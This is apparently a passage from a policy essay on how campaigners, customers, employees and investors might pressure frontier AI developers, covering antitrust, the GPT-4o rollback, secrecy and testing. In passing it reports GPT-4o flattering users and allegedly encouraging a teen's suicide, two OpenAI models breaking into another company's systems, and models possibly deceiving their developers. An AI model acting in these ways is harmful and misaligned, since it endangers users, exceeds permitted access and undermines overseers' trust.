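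Other joint efforts have had an easier time. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed manufacturers to stop making the least efficient washing machines, because buyers would save more on electricity than they lost in choice. In 2019 the Justice Department began investigating four carmakers that had agreed with California on stricter emission limits than federal law was about to require, but it dropped the case within months. Technology companies also share digital fingerprints of terrorist material through a joint forum, although it took them years to set up, as Vykhrest (2025) points out in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*.

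No court seems to have ruled on whether a joint pause in AI would violate antitrust law. Developers that agree on how to test models probably run little antitrust risk, since their products still compete. An agreement to release nothing for three months would be much riskier. A company that publicly says it will pause if the others do runs a risk between these two, because officials could read the statement as an invitation to collude. Companies may lawfully lobby the government together, however, and the employees and executives who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support the effort. A pause that a law requires or expressly permits would avoid the antitrust problem.

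### Customers and users

Home Depot sold the loggers' wood to the public, and McDonald's sold the farmers' eggs. Frontier AI developers have no obvious intermediary of this kind. They sell directly to hundreds of millions of people, and to businesses that worry more about leaks and wrong answers than about catastrophes.

Some developers are easier to reach because they sell directly to the public. A ChatGPT user can switch to another assistant in minutes, while no lumber buyer could drop a logging company that easily. When campaigners cannot hurt a producer directly, they can press its suppliers and distributors, as Baron describes. Opponents of the death penalty, for example, pressed the makers of drugs that American states used in executions. By 2016 the large manufacturers had blocked sales for that purpose, which were a tiny part of their business. Several states then turned to small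 pharmacies for the drugs or to other methods of execution.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google stand between AI developers and business customers, but they would lose a lot of money by refusing to deal with a developer. They rent computing power to developers, own stakes in some of them and sell AI models to businesses. Universities, hospitals and local governments buy less, but they have public duties and could put conditions in their contracts, much as universities did with Nike.

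Users may also want less caution than campaigners do. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without notice. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter people less. Thousands of users complained, and some said they had lost a friend. The next day Sam Altman promised to restore the old model for paying users, and they had it back within a week. OpenAI also said it would make GPT-5 warmer.

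No safety campaign has moved OpenAI as quickly as the users who wanted GPT-4o back. Their request was easy to meet, because OpenAI still had the model and only had to offer it again. The users were also numerous, angry and already paying. But they won back a model that some people considered dangerous. Later that month, parents in California sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their teenage son's suicide.

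But the episode does not show that users dislike safety in general. In April of that year, other users had complained that an update made GPT-4o absurdly flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Both groups were reacting to how the assistant spoke to them, which they could judge. Neither could see whether OpenAI had tested the model for help with biological weapons. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said that about one user in a thousand still chose it each day. Users can win changes in how an assistant speaks to them, but they are unlikely to notice, let alone protest, when a developer skips a test.

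### Harms that lie ahead, and secrecy

Campaigns over clothing and policing gained much of their force from deaths that had already happened. Campaigners against catastrophic AI risks have no such deaths to point to. People also disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, which makes it easier for a company to call the campaigners' demands unreasonable.

Yet a campaign over an uncertain harm can succeed. In 1998 and 1999 European campaigners persuaded supermarkets to take genetically modified ingredients out of their own-brand food, although nobody had shown that the ingredients made anyone ill. The supermarkets could buy other ingredients cheaply, and shoppers disliked the idea of the food whatever the evidence. There have also now been incidents involving AI. In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and within months outside evaluators had places in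 developers' offices. But a campaign that depends on incidents has to wait for them, and the worst incident might come without a smaller one first.

Developers keep their unreleased models secret, which makes their promises harder to check than a promise not to buy soy from cleared land. Companies in other industries keep secrets too, as Nike did with its inspection reports until someone leaked one. Researchers measured the errors in facial recognition software without the companies' help, and OpenAI's exit agreements became public because former staff had copies. Outsiders can likewise test any model on sale and find out about anything that many employees know.

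Civil society groups can't directly examine a model that only a few people inside a company use, so they depend on evaluators the company admits or employees willing to speak. A factory inspector can at least see a barred window, while an evaluator may have no reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its developers. The other industries offer less help with this than with any other proposed difference.

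### Which pressure suits which demand

Campaigners who want disclosure have the most tools. Shareholder proposals have led companies to publish more about climate risk, and could do the same for AI at Microsoft or Amazon, where no founder controls the vote. At Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, scorecards and journalists are more likely to work. They work best when they can point to a deadline the company set for itself, as The Midas Project did with xAI. However, companies may respond by writing longer documents and changing nothing else.

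The best way to press for outside testing depends on whether the model is on sale. Researchers can test a public product without permission, and naming the company gives it a reason to fix any faults before the next test. Getting a company to allow testing inside it takes pressure from someone who can cost it money, such as a large customer or an investor. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* found that companies targeted by activist investors spent more on cutting their emissions, even at some cost to their profits, so investors can sometimes change a company's practices as well as its reporting. *Through the Mud or in the Boardroom* (Eesley, Decelles and Lenox, 2021) found that lawsuits and shareholder votes were associated with investors' perception of risk, while protests and boycotts were associated with media attention. A lawsuit over a specific failure may therefore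 do more for testing than a demonstration. Campaigners should also ask developers to let evaluators say publicly what the company refused to show them, which takes little effort and makes a weak audit visible.

Employees are well placed to demand better whistleblower terms because they know what they signed, can tell whether the company has changed it, and have leverage over a company that needs to hire them. Former employees and one reporter won the change at OpenAI in six days. Recruits could ask for the terms in writing before accepting an offer, and a group of them could publish the answers. No company has accepted the demand that staff be allowed to publish confidential information after other channels fail, so that would probably need a law.

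Lasting limits on use are harder to win. Employees can win such limits when they are hard to replace, and customers can add to the pressure, as they did at OpenAI. But another supplier will often take the contract, and a government customer may punish the company that refuses. The company can also delete its promise once its staff have less power. A better demand is a contract with someone who can enforce it, as the unions can by taking clothing brands to arbitration. No AI developer has signed such a contract with a civil society group.

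Pausing is the demand least suited to a campaign against one company, for the reasons in the calculation above. A developer may pause for its own reasons, as Anthropic has, and public criticism may make that a little more likely. To make all developers pause, campaigners need governments, and the study of oil companies suggests that testifying at a hearing is more useful for that than protesting outside a company. Scholars Strategy Network (2013), summarising King's research on campaigns for corporate responsibility, likewise concludes that such campaigns are easily watered down and that advocates do better when they work with government.

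Campaigners could still ask each developer to publish the conditions under which it would join a general pause and the evidence it would accept that its rivals had stopped. Developers would give up almost nothing by doing so. Each would have to write its own statement, so that the statements did not look like an agreement between them. Legislators drafting a bill could then see where the conditions already overlap.
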